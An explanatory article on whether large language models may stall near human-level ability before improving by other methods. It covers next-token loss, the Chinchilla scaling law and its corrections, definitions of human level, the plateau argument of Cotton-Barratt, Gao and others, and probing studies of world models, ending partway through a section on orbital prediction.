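# Pseudo-plateaus in AI capability: whether models stall near human-level concepts before passing them

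## How language models learn from text, and what human level means

A pseudo-plateau in AI capability is a period when capability levels off temporarily, then rises again once a different way of improving takes over. Some writers on AI expect one near human level in large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models start by learning from text that people wrote. The forecast depends on how that learning works and on which people "human level" refers to.

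### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 of them for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019). The first and largest stage of training, pre-training, uses existing text. The training program runs a passage through the model, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a large model has many billions. A model with no training beyond this stage is called a base model.

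Language models train on far more text than a person could read. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised) puts the largest training sets of 2024 at around 10 trillion tokens, and one token at about 0.8 of an English word. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need some 60,000 years to read that much.

Researchers score a model's predictions by its loss, which is its average surprise at the tokens that actually come next. The surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For example, if the text so far is "The farmer sold the" and a model gives the next word, "horse", a probability of 1/8, its loss on that token is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. A better model that gives "horse" a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. Each halving of the probability adds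 one bit, so a probability of 1/1,000 gives a loss of about 10 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. Others report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a guess among eight equally likely tokens.

Even the best possible predictor has some loss, called the irreducible loss. Suppose a story reaches the words "the coin came up" and the coin was fair. Someone who watched the coin land would know the answer, but the predictor has only the preceding text. The best it can do is give "heads" and "tails" a probability of 1/2 each, for a loss of 1 bit. A predictor that gives "heads" 90% has a higher average loss, about 1.7 bits, because its loss is so large when the answer is "tails". Names, typing errors and free choices of wording are also partly unpredictable.

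People are bad at this task. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which players moved through a web page one token at a time, guessing each token before seeing it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, got 56%, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, roughly five hours of play, still scored between 26% and 32%. People also did worse than fairly small models in a second game, which estimated the probabilities they gave to possible next tokens instead of scoring single guesses.

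The contest was a little unfair to the human players because they had never studied how the software splits words into tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' advantage may come from storing more general knowledge than a person does. Either way, nobody would have called that 125-million-parameter model as capable as a person at anything else, so skill at predicting text does not translate directly into equal skill at the things the text is about.

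### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as developers enlarge the model and the training set. A formula fitted to that fall is a scaling law, and the standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss after pre-training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants A and B set how large those two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

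The size term, A/N^a, shrinks slowly when the exponent a is small. Halving it requires multiplying the number of parameters, N, by 2^(1/a), which is about ten when a is 0.3. Quartering it takes a hundred times the parameters, and neither increase changes the data term. This is one reason the last part of the loss is hard to remove. The 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes another, which is that networks learn superficial patterns first.

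Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula so they could decide how to split a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of computation as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. People took from this a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation, but developers who care about running costs now deliberately train small models on many more tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)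 explains.

The rule has held up better than the formula's constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, and found that the 2022 formula fitted them badly. The paper had rounded its exponents too far, and the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, an error the original team confirmed. The uncorrected formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the paper's own advice, while the refitted formula gives about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) then found that the 2022 paper left its models' parameter counts ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stays near 20 under any of three interpretations.

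The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to training runs on a different collection of web pages, with the two exponents constrained to be equal, and got different values.

| Fit (loss in nats) | E | Size term | Data term | Growth in N that halves the size term | Growth in D that halves the data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
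| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 406/N^0.339 | 411/D^0.285 | 7.7 times | 11.4 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482/N^0.348 | 2,085/D^0.366 | 7.3 times | 6.7 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 521/N^0.353 | 1,488/D^0.353 | 7.1 times | 7.1 times |

With the corrected figures, halving either term takes about seven times as many parameters or as much data, somewhat less than the tenfold increase in the round-number example. Halving both terms takes about 50 times the computation, because computation grows with N multiplied by D.

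The correction matters more for estimating how much a model has left to learn. With Chinchilla's own size and data, the refitted formula gives a loss of about 1.97 nats. Of this, 1.82 is irreducible and about 0.16 is removable, split almost evenly between size and data. With the 2022 constants, the removable part was 0.23, so the refit cut it by about a third. Even the refitted figure is uncertain, because the standard error on E, the irreducible loss, is 0.03 by itself. Researchers can't measure E directly, so they infer it from the value the fitted curve approaches as size and data grow, and the curve is less reliable far from the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's errors grew as the gap in computation widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicted. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that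 extrapolates more accurately in most of its tests.

Loss also differs from skill at a particular task, so a smooth loss curve doesn't show how a given skill will change with scale. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) reports that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from small models that together used about 0.1% of the resources of the final one. Across the 202 tasks of BIG-Bench, a broad benchmark, performance tended to rise with scale overall, but on single tasks it could rise gradually, jump, stay level or get worse.

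### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

A base model continues text. If it is given an instruction, it may well add more instructions, since the text could continue that way. Developers therefore train it further, often with reinforcement learning. The model produces its own answers, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a person's judgment or an automatic check for correctness. If a web page contains the incorrect line "17 × 24 = 398", pre-training on that page pushes the model towards 398. Reinforcement learning with a checker rewards the correct answer, 408, whether or not anyone has written down the steps for reaching it. The argument for a plateau near human level mainly concerns pre-training, where the target is always something already in the text.

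### Which humans?

Much of the writing on human-level AI uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually to mean a machine that can do the intellectual tasks people can. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, point out that such definitions leave open the question "which people?" At least four answers are in use.

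One standard for human level is the average person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a slightly higher standard, a well-educated adult.

A system can also be compared with specialists, people trained in the task at hand. Morris and colleagues mostly do this. Their "Competent" level is the median of adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English prose only with that of people fluent in English. Their "Expert" level is the 90th percentile of the same group. It is easy to confuse the specialist standard with that of a typical person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a definition common in expert surveys, a machine that can do most jobs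 no worse than "a typical human" would. For a job like surgery, this presumably means a typical surgeon, since a typical human cannot do surgery.

The best specialist is a much harder standard, and the same report uses a separate term for systems that match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Everything that people collectively know and can do is a higher standard still. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their definition. It also differs from "Superhuman", the top level in Morris and colleagues' scheme, which means outperforming every individual person. A system could outperform every mathematician individually and still be unable to do what all of them accomplish together over fifty years.

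These standards can be far apart. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a logarithmic scale for the distance. In its simplest version, each step up means that a tenth as many people in the world could do the task, so one person in 100,000 could do a task five steps above one that nearly everyone can do. The placement of particular tasks is tentative because the researchers used a language model to extrapolate from school and psychological tests to the world population.

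*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human" is too poorly defined for any theory to use as a comparison, because people differ so much in their education and tools. That seems right about the phrase "human level" on its own, but the vagueness is less of a problem when a writer specifies which people and which test they mean.

How a model compares with humans also depends on the ability being measured. Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total across all ten was 57%.

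A model can know about more subjects than any one person and still do much worse than an ordinary chemist on hard chemistry questions, as GPT-4 did. By Bowman's account, it outperformed qualified people on many graduate and professional exams, across more subjects than any one person masters. *GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, with colleagues, 2023) presented 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with more than half an hour per question and free use of the web. On the hardest 198 questions, GPT-4 scored 39%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), where blind guessing would give 25%. The human scores cover all 448 questions, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-4 was far behind the specialists.

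That gap has since closed on this test. Romero and colleagues report that leading models score 85–88% on the hardest questions, compared with about 70% for specialists. The 70% is an average across people who have or nearly have a doctorate, so it does not show how the models compare with the best chemist alive.

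## What a pseudo-plateau is and the argument for expecting one

A flat stretch counts as a pseudo-plateau only if progress resumes through a different way of improving. "Pseudo-plateau" is a descriptive label rather than an established technical term, and some forecasters use "imitation plateau" for much the same scenario. Nobody can see the later rise while the curve is still flat, so a pseudo-plateau in progress is easy to confuse with other flat stretches.

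### What else can look flat

A ceiling is a level that a method cannot pass however far anyone scales it. The irreducible loss is an example, because once a model reaches it, making the model bigger won't lower the loss any further. Leo Gao (2021), in *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models*, points out that the early scaling laws, extrapolated far enough, head towards a loss of zero. Since the irreducible loss is above zero, the curve has to bend somewhere.

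A general slowdown is a fall in the pace of progress at whatever level AI systems have reached. Cal Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* raised that possibility in August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. Developers might run short of money, chips or ideas, and those shortages have no particular connection with human ability. A general slowdown also implies nothing about whether or when progress will recover.

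A benchmark is saturated when its score can no longer rise as systems improve. In a note added in June 2026 to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes gives the example of a chess engine taking a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. The engine solves the puzzles but knows nothing about sport, so it scores 50%. The 2026 version of the engine Stockfish easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, yet all three would score 50% on this test.

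A flat stretch in a training curve is a period in which one skill barely improves while training continues. Flat stretches can also appear when researchers plot a skill against model size. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that scores on some BIG-Bench tasks stayed near zero as models grew and then jumped. The scoring method can cause part of this flatness. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and a model earns credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently, will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per digit it succeeds about 3% of the time, and at 90% about 35%. Per-digit accuracy can therefore rise steadily from 50% to 70% while the score barely changes.

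Some flat stretches in capability are real but aren't pseudo-plateaus. Gao describes a scenario in which a model's reasoning improves very slowly over many orders of magnitude of scale because the model is still learning easier things, such as the names of famous people. Its reasoning then improves suddenly. This resembles a pseudo-plateau, but the training method never changes, and where the flat stretch occurs doesn't depend on human ability.

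An observer can rule out benchmark saturation as the cause of flat scores by setting a harder test. Telling a ceiling from a pseudo-plateau is more difficult because the two curves look the same until the pseudo-plateau ends and performance rises again. Until then, the observer needs an argument about why the curve is flat.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for expecting a pseudo-plateau near human level goes roughly as follows.

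1. Language models make their early gains by taking over concepts that people already express in words.
2. That source runs out near human level, meaning roughly the best that specialists have written down.
3. To improve further, a model has to model the processes that generated the text, which are the writers' thinking and the events they report on.
4. Modelling those processes is much harder than taking over the concepts.
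5. Models can manage it eventually, or developers can replace it with another method.

Gao (2023), in *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, argues that a model trained on text will learn the test people use to decide whether something is a tree, because that test predicts what people do and write. A fake tree that fools everyone passes this test. To detect the fake, the model would have to learn something about trees that people have missed, which would do little to help it predict what people write.

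*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (Roger Dearnaley, 2023) uses a thought experiment to argue that human text can take a model only so far ("FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively fast). Suppose a network with enough capacity to simulate a person with an IQ of 1,000, if such a number means anything, is pre-trained on the internet. It will never simulate that person, because nobody with an IQ even above 200 wrote any of the text. It will instead use the extra capacity to simulate more accurately the people who did write it, most of whom are fairly ordinary. Dearnaley does allow that a model could somewhat exceed the level of these writers. Groups of people produce encyclopedia articles and scientific papers slowly, with many rounds of editing, and a large enough model could learn to write such things in a single pass. So even on this view a base model might beat any individual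 writer at some tasks, and "near human level" is only approximate.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises combine to give a flat stretch. On a scale where 100 is the level of the best specialists, imitation starts at 20 and closes half of the remaining gap to 100 each year. Another method starts at zero and gains 18 points a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
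|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| Other method | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 | 72 | 90 | 108 | 126 |
| Best system | 20 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 97.5 | 108 | 126 |

The best available system gains 40 points in the first year, 2.5 in the fifth and 18 in the seventh. Both methods change gradually, and the plateau is the period when imitation has almost stopped improving but the alternative hasn't yet caught up.

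If the alternative gained 30 points a year instead, it would match imitation at 90 in year 3 and reach 120 in year 4. The plateau would shrink to one or two slower years, which people would probably attribute to noise. If the alternative gained nothing, the best system would keep approaching 100 but never pass it. The real methods are also less separate than these two rows, because developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a model that pre-training has already made capable. That head start would shorten the plateau.

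The toy numbers include two cases in which the argument fails. If premise 4 is false, modelling the processes behind the text is not much harder than adopting human concepts, so a model moves from one to the other without much delay and there is no plateau. If premise 5 is false, neither models nor developers ever find a way forward, and the plateau is permanent. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* attributes a view close to this to sceptics such as Gary Marcus, who expect ever better approximations of existing human knowledge but no leap beyond it. The essay replies in part that prediction at sufficient scale has produced abilities that nobody designed, and that developers have been adding other kinds of training since ChatGPT, so the models no longer depend on predicting internet text alone.

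Dropping the other premises moves the plateau or removes the reason to expect it at any particular point. If early gains came from models working out the underlying processes, rather than from taking over people's concepts, there would be no particular reason to expect a plateau at human level. If the concepts do come from people, the supply might still run out at a different point than the argument assumes. The plateau would come later and higher if text contains more than any person has extracted from it, for example because two facts that fit together appear in fields with no readers in common. It could also come lower, if much of what specialists know is never written down.

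Premise 3 is easy to overlook. A model might improve well beyond the best specialists without modelling anything new, by using more existing concepts, faster and with fewer mistakes. The difficulty of modelling the generating processes would then matter little, at least until that kind of improvement also ran out.

Whether AI plateaus may also vary by subject. In a postscript, Dearnaley exempts mathematics and perhaps programming from most of his argument, because software can check a proof or test a program quickly and easily. He suggests that AI could far surpass human mathematicians long before it far surpasses human scientists in fields where results take much longer to check. A single curve for "AI capability" would average these subjects and might show a plateau that none of them has.

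### Emulators and the special status of human level

Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a version of the argument in *On the future of language models* (2023), when GPT-4 was the leading model. He notes that he does not work directly on language models, and he reasons from the kind of technology they are. He describes machine learning in general as reimplementing human intelligence, and language models as emulating the collective intelligence that people have already put into writing. This description applies to base models, which he calls foundation models.

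Cotton-Barratt describes such a model as an approximation to an approximation of W_Omega, the true distribution of human writing, which gives the right probability for every possible continuation of every text. People have only written one body of text, so it isn't obvious what "true distribution" means. He suggests including writing from worlds close to ours, some slightly in the future, and giving less weight to worlds that are further away.

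W_Omega would be very powerful. To predict the later pages of a long text, it would need a detailed picture of the author's psychology, whoever the author was. It would also contain implicit information about which untested scientific theories are plausible continuations of current research. It would be less useful for radically advanced technology, because a passage describing such technology is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a report from a distant possible world. Even a perfect predictor would therefore treat the passage as fiction.

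W_Text is the best that machine learning could get from existing writing. The network can be larger than any built so far, though not astronomically large, and the computing budget is finite (Cotton-Barratt suggests all the world's computers for a year). It falls short of W_Omega partly because it has less computation. Cotton-Barratt's example is a text with a question about the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. W_Omega would usually answer correctly, but W_Text would almost always get it wrong, because a network does only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token, and the text has no space for intermediate steps. W_Text also learns only from text, which may not contain enough information to determine what something is like if only a handful of people have ever described it, or everyone has described it badly.

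Actual models, which Cotton-Barratt labels W_i, approximate W_Text. They train on less text and learn less from it. He compares them to a drunk version of W_Text, with stronger models being less drunk.

This chain doesn't by itself put a plateau near human level. W_Omega predicts far better than any person, and W_Text may too. The connection to human level comes from what the models produce. A foundation model continues a text as people would be likely to, and unless the prompt narrows down the author, it averages over many possible authors. If a writer would probably have made a mistake at some point, a perfect prediction includes the mistake.

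That is why Cotton-Barratt expects progress in these systems to slow somewhere near peak human performance. He rejects, at least for these systems, the common argument that nothing is special about human level, so a system improving rapidly towards it will probably go rapidly past it. The argument works well for many machines. Cranes did not stall at the weight a strong person can lift, because their designers were never trying to match people, whereas an emulator's designers are trying to do that. A forger who gets steadily better at imitating Vermeer ends up with something very like a Vermeer, and there is no reason for the same practice to produce a better painter. Cotton-Barratt therefore considers it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into the far superhuman range.

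He limits this to abilities that a model has copied from its training text, such as knowing the law or giving strategic advice. The training process also has abilities, like learning a language and probably generalising from patterns. These have no human target, so the common argument still applies to them. The two kinds of ability are probably not so separate. Good strategic advice depends heavily on generalising from patterns, so a system that became much better than people at generalising would presumably give better advice, unless its training or prompt held it to what a human adviser would say.

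Cotton-Barratt inferred a slower takeoff from the expected slowdown. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to changing the world beyond recognition. Once emulation stops producing gains, developers have to rely on other methods, such as training models on results or building software around them. He thought it plausible that there would be several years of transformative growth, instead of weeks or months, before the world became unrecognizable.

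Even if the quality of answers plateaued, their effects might not, since a machine can produce human-level answers very quickly and cheaply. By his estimate, GPT-4 cost about ten cents for 750 words in mid-2023. That is ten minutes of typing, so it worked out to about 60 cents an hour, or perhaps 5% of the minimum wage in a rich country. He also said that some other form of AI might overtake language models. If it did not work by emulation, the common argument about passing human level would apply again.

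The inference to a slower takeoff is weaker than the point about emulators. Emulation stops producing gains near peak human performance, but that is very little evidence about the speed of whatever comes next. In the toy calculation, this limit determines the first row but not the second.

### A broken trend line

One reader objected that the limit of predicting human text is superintelligence, and credited this view to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The reader added that the training text includes material no person composed, such as the output of statistical programs, and that predicting it well is already a superhuman skill.

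Cotton-Barratt replied that the trend line breaks near human level, because the mechanism behind the earlier improvement stops working and its replacements are probably a bit slower. He did not mean that scaled-up language models would do nothing superhuman.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because the objection is about the limit of prediction (W_Omega or something close to it), while Cotton-Barratt is concerned with what happens on the way there, at a scale someone can pay for. Under the corrected scaling law, each halving of a model's removable loss takes about 50 times the computation. A superintelligent limit could therefore exist and still be much too expensive to approach by prediction alone.

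His reply also affects what would count as evidence against him. Base models would have to surpass the best specialists in abilities that people put into writing, at about the old pace and with nothing added except text and computation. One superhuman skill would not be enough. If models surpass the specialists only after developers add reinforcement learning, that supports his claim that a new mechanism is needed. But if progress didn't slow along the way, it also counts against his claim about speed. Testing the forecast therefore requires knowing how developers trained a model as well as how well it performs.

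Another reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay pointed out that much depends on the data. The same network architecture, trained on readings from one model of weather station, will learn to predict the next reading, and its accuracy will have no particular connection to how well people do that task. The same is true of web server logs, error reports from crashed programs and DNA sequences. The reader observed that language models don't perform much like humans on such material.

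This refines the argument for a plateau more than it rebuts it. It ties the expected plateau to human-written text, so a network with no other limits could surpass people without stalling wherever its data came from another source. Ordinary training sets mix the two kinds of data, so the boundary is also less clear. Gao makes a similar observation about log files in internet text. Even a single scientific paper contains both a person's explanation and measurements whose values no person chose.

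### LLM plateau-ism

Byrnes uses "LLM plateau-ist" for someone who instead expects large language models, and usually also systems somewhat further removed from them, to level off before they become transformative AI. He defines transformative AI as AI that would radically change the world. In a footnote, he allows a weaker version, in which language models keep improving but so slowly that some other approach produces transformative AI first.

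Byrnes counts himself a plateau-ist but gives no argument for the view, because he worries that explaining what language models lack would help someone build it. He sorts his fellow plateau-ists into two main groups. Some have a theory of what transformative AI requires and think language models aren't built to do it. Others look at current models, are not very impressed, and expect the world to run out of data or computing power before the models get good enough.

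Neither reason depends on human-written text running out near human level. Plateau-ists care about the level of capability needed to transform the world, and they expect a different kind of AI to reach it. The strict version of their view predicts a ceiling for language models, but it can also predict a pseudo-plateau for the best AI of any kind, with a flat stretch followed by a rise. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) forecast such a sequence, in which language models level off short of general intelligence and become useful tools throughout the economy, and then someone develops a different approach, probably in the 2030s.

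Plateau-ism also doesn't imply that powerful AI is far away. In 2023 Byrnes was fairly confident that transformative AI would not arrive that year and probably not the next, but he thought ten or twenty years was plenty of time for researchers to invent and scale up something new. He was also annoyed by people who took a plateau in language models as proof that AI poses no serious danger.

In his June 2026 note, Byrnes stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau", which he blamed on sloppy thinking. He wrote that he should have described a school of thought in which language models might keep getting better at some things indefinitely but always remain bad at others that are essential for transforming the world. He illustrated this with the chess engine that scored 50%. The engine's chess never levelled off, though its score could be called a plateau, since further progress at chess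 would never teach it any sports trivia.

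## Learning human concepts and modelling the processes behind the text

According to the third premise of the plateau argument, once a model has learned the concepts in human writing, it has to model the processes that produced the writing before it can improve much further. Learning the concepts and modelling the processes are different achievements, but a good answer may not show which one led to it.

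A model has learned a language-encoded concept when it draws the same distinction that people draw with a word. If it has learned the concept of inflation, it can distinguish inflation from a single price rise and continue an article about inflation much as an economist would. A model has modelled a process that generates text when something inside it corresponds to a cause of the text and affects its predictions accordingly. The causes of a news report on inflation include shop prices, the method statisticians use to average them, and the reporter's reasoning.

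*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) defines a world model in a way that researchers can test. A language model contains a world model if researchers can use its internal activity to recover a relevant property of the world behind the data, and if that activity also helps cause its predictions.

### Three ways to model an encyclopedia

Gao describes three ways to model Wikipedia articles, all of which could produce exactly the same articles. A model could learn only the correlations between words. It could represent the things the articles describe, such as sunsets, Canada geese and cups of coffee, and how people observe those things, form beliefs about them and put the beliefs into words. Or it could track the position and momentum of every particle on Earth, and so simulate both the geese and the Wikipedia editors.

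The third premise needs to distinguish human concepts from the processes that generate the text, but Gao's second option includes both. The concept of a goose is already in the language, whereas the editor's thinking and the flight of the geese are generating processes. A model could have most of the concepts and capture very little of the processes. A useful model of a process keeps a few important variables and drops almost everything else, so the premise doesn't require simulating particles.

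Planetary orbits have similar levels, and they are easier to test. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares a hypothetical network that learns Mars's position in the sky directly, as a curve over time, with one that uses Johannes Kepler's discovery that the orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton's law of gravity is deeper still, because the ellipse follows from it. All three can predict Mars's position, but the curve can't predict Jupiter's. The ellipse works for any planet, and Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples.

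### Resolution

Whether training favours a deeper model depends partly on how narrowly the data pin down the state of the world that produced them, which Gao calls the resolution of the data. Suppose the world could be in any of 1,024 equally likely states, and 64 of them could have produced a given text. The text cuts the possibilities by a factor of 16, so it carries 4 bits of evidence about the world. If a second text cuts them to four, the two together carry 8 bits.

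Gao's example is a coin toss. If the data record only which side landed up, a random number generator predicts them as well as a physics simulation would, with far less computation. If the data are a high-definition video of the toss, the coin's speed and spin in the early frames largely determine the later frames, so modelling the mechanics helps to predict them.

Resolution also limits what a perfect predictor could learn. If a body of text fits several possible worlds equally well, no amount of training on it will teach a model which one is real.

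### When the deeper model is cheaper

Adding new kinds of data raises the resolution and affects the three approaches differently. Gao considers adding tweets to a collection of Wikipedia articles. The two have little in common beyond grammar, so a word-level model has to learn the tweets almost from scratch, while a model of how people think can reuse most of what it has already learned.

Suppose a word-level model uses 10 units of a network's capacity for each source of data, while a process model uses 50 units once and 2 more per source. The process model then uses less capacity in total when there are seven or more sources.

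| Number of sources | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level model | 10 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 200 |
| Process model | 52 | 56 | 62 | 64 | 70 | 90 |

The process model requires less in total from the seventh source on. In general, it requires less once the number of sources exceeds the one-off requirement divided by the saving per source, here 50/8, or 6.25. With a one-off requirement of 500, this would happen at the 63rd source. The fourth premise of the plateau argument, that processes are much harder to model than concepts, can be read as a claim that the one-off requirement is high. A high requirement delays the point at which the process model requires less, but prevents it only if the supply of new sources runs out first.

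Training might still miss the solution with the lower total, because it proceeds by many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss on the current text. A network that already has word-level models of six sources can add a seventh for 10 units. Starting a process model for that source would take 52, and a partly built process model may not improve any prediction. A large network with spare capacity might develop both kinds of model, but this isn't guaranteed.

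Language models do seem to save work in this way. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied models reading about objects being put into boxes and moved around. When asked about one box, the models tended to gather the relevant parts of the text and work out that box's contents. They did not keep track of every box as they read. Either method can answer the question, but the first requires less tracking.

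Another obstacle Gao points to is that a lot of information is lost between an event and someone's description of it. People's beliefs about a phenomenon are much easier to model than the phenomenon itself. A model trained on papers about earthquakes can get a low loss by learning what seismologists believe, including their mistakes. As with the fake tree, knowing more than seismologists do about how a fault slips would do little to help the model predict what they write.

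He proposed adding data about the phenomenon from sources other than people, which for earthquakes might mean raw seismograph readings. He expected resolution to be fairly easy to raise, and also suggested images, video, text in many languages and automatically generated mathematical proofs. Text in more languages makes word-level modelling more demanding, but it does less to close this gap because it still consists of people's descriptions of the world.

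Some companies are now betting heavily on data other than text. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that two start-ups working on models that use such data recently raised large sums: World Labs raised $1 billion and AMI Labs over $1 billion. Other start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads, because first-person video of ordinary tasks is much scarcer than text.

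### A board the network never saw

The arguments so far leave open which kind of model a network learns. Researchers can check this most easily when they know exactly what process generated the text, as with a board game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on transcripts of Othello, a game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Each move was a token for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network never saw the board or the rules.

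After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed from the training set every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network had an internal version of the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Their probe classified each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer it was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with at least 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

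They then altered the activations so that the probe read one disc as the other colour, and checked whether the predicted moves suited the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves. Predictions from the unaltered activations averaged 2.68. The method worked as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, with averages of 0.06 and 2.59. The network therefore used its encoding of the board, and could apply it to positions unlike any in training.

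Linear probes, which are simpler, had failed, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes work on the same network if they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

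The random games contain no human ideas about Othello, so the network learned the process without first learning human concepts. This counts against a version of the plateau argument in which models must finish learning concepts before they start on processes. But the process is tiny, and the legal moves depend directly on it.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

In Othello, the moves so far determine the board completely. The causes of a text are usually uncertain, so a good predictor of text has to keep track of their probabilities.

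Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 at random, and repeats this forever. An observer who knows the pattern but not the machine's current position starts with a probability of 1/3 for each position. If the machine then prints 0, it was either the fixed 0 or a random 0. The fixed 0 is twice as likely, so the observer now gives a probability of 2/3 that the next digit is 1. If another 0 appears instead, the first must have been the random digit and the second the fixed one, so the digit after that is certain to be 1.

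Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this sort of updating in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers on data generated by hidden processes with three to five states. They found that a linear map could recover an ideal observer's probabilities from the network's activations, even where those probabilities form a fractal pattern.

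One process generated two random digits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. The process had five hidden states, but an ideal observer can hold 36 different sets of beliefs about them, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. The network still represented these beliefs separately. Distances between its internal states matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched next-digit probabilities with an R² of only 0.31.

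Shai and colleagues explain that two beliefs may imply the same thing about the next token but different things about later ones. A network that merged them would eventually have higher loss. This is a reason to think that learning to predict one token at a time can teach a network about much more than the next token.

The jump from five states to 36 also gives some support to the fourth premise. A process that is simple to run can still be hard to predict, because the predictor has to learn the mechanism and then infer the process's current state from limited evidence.

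### Kepler or Newton

The result for planetary orbits is less encouraging. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

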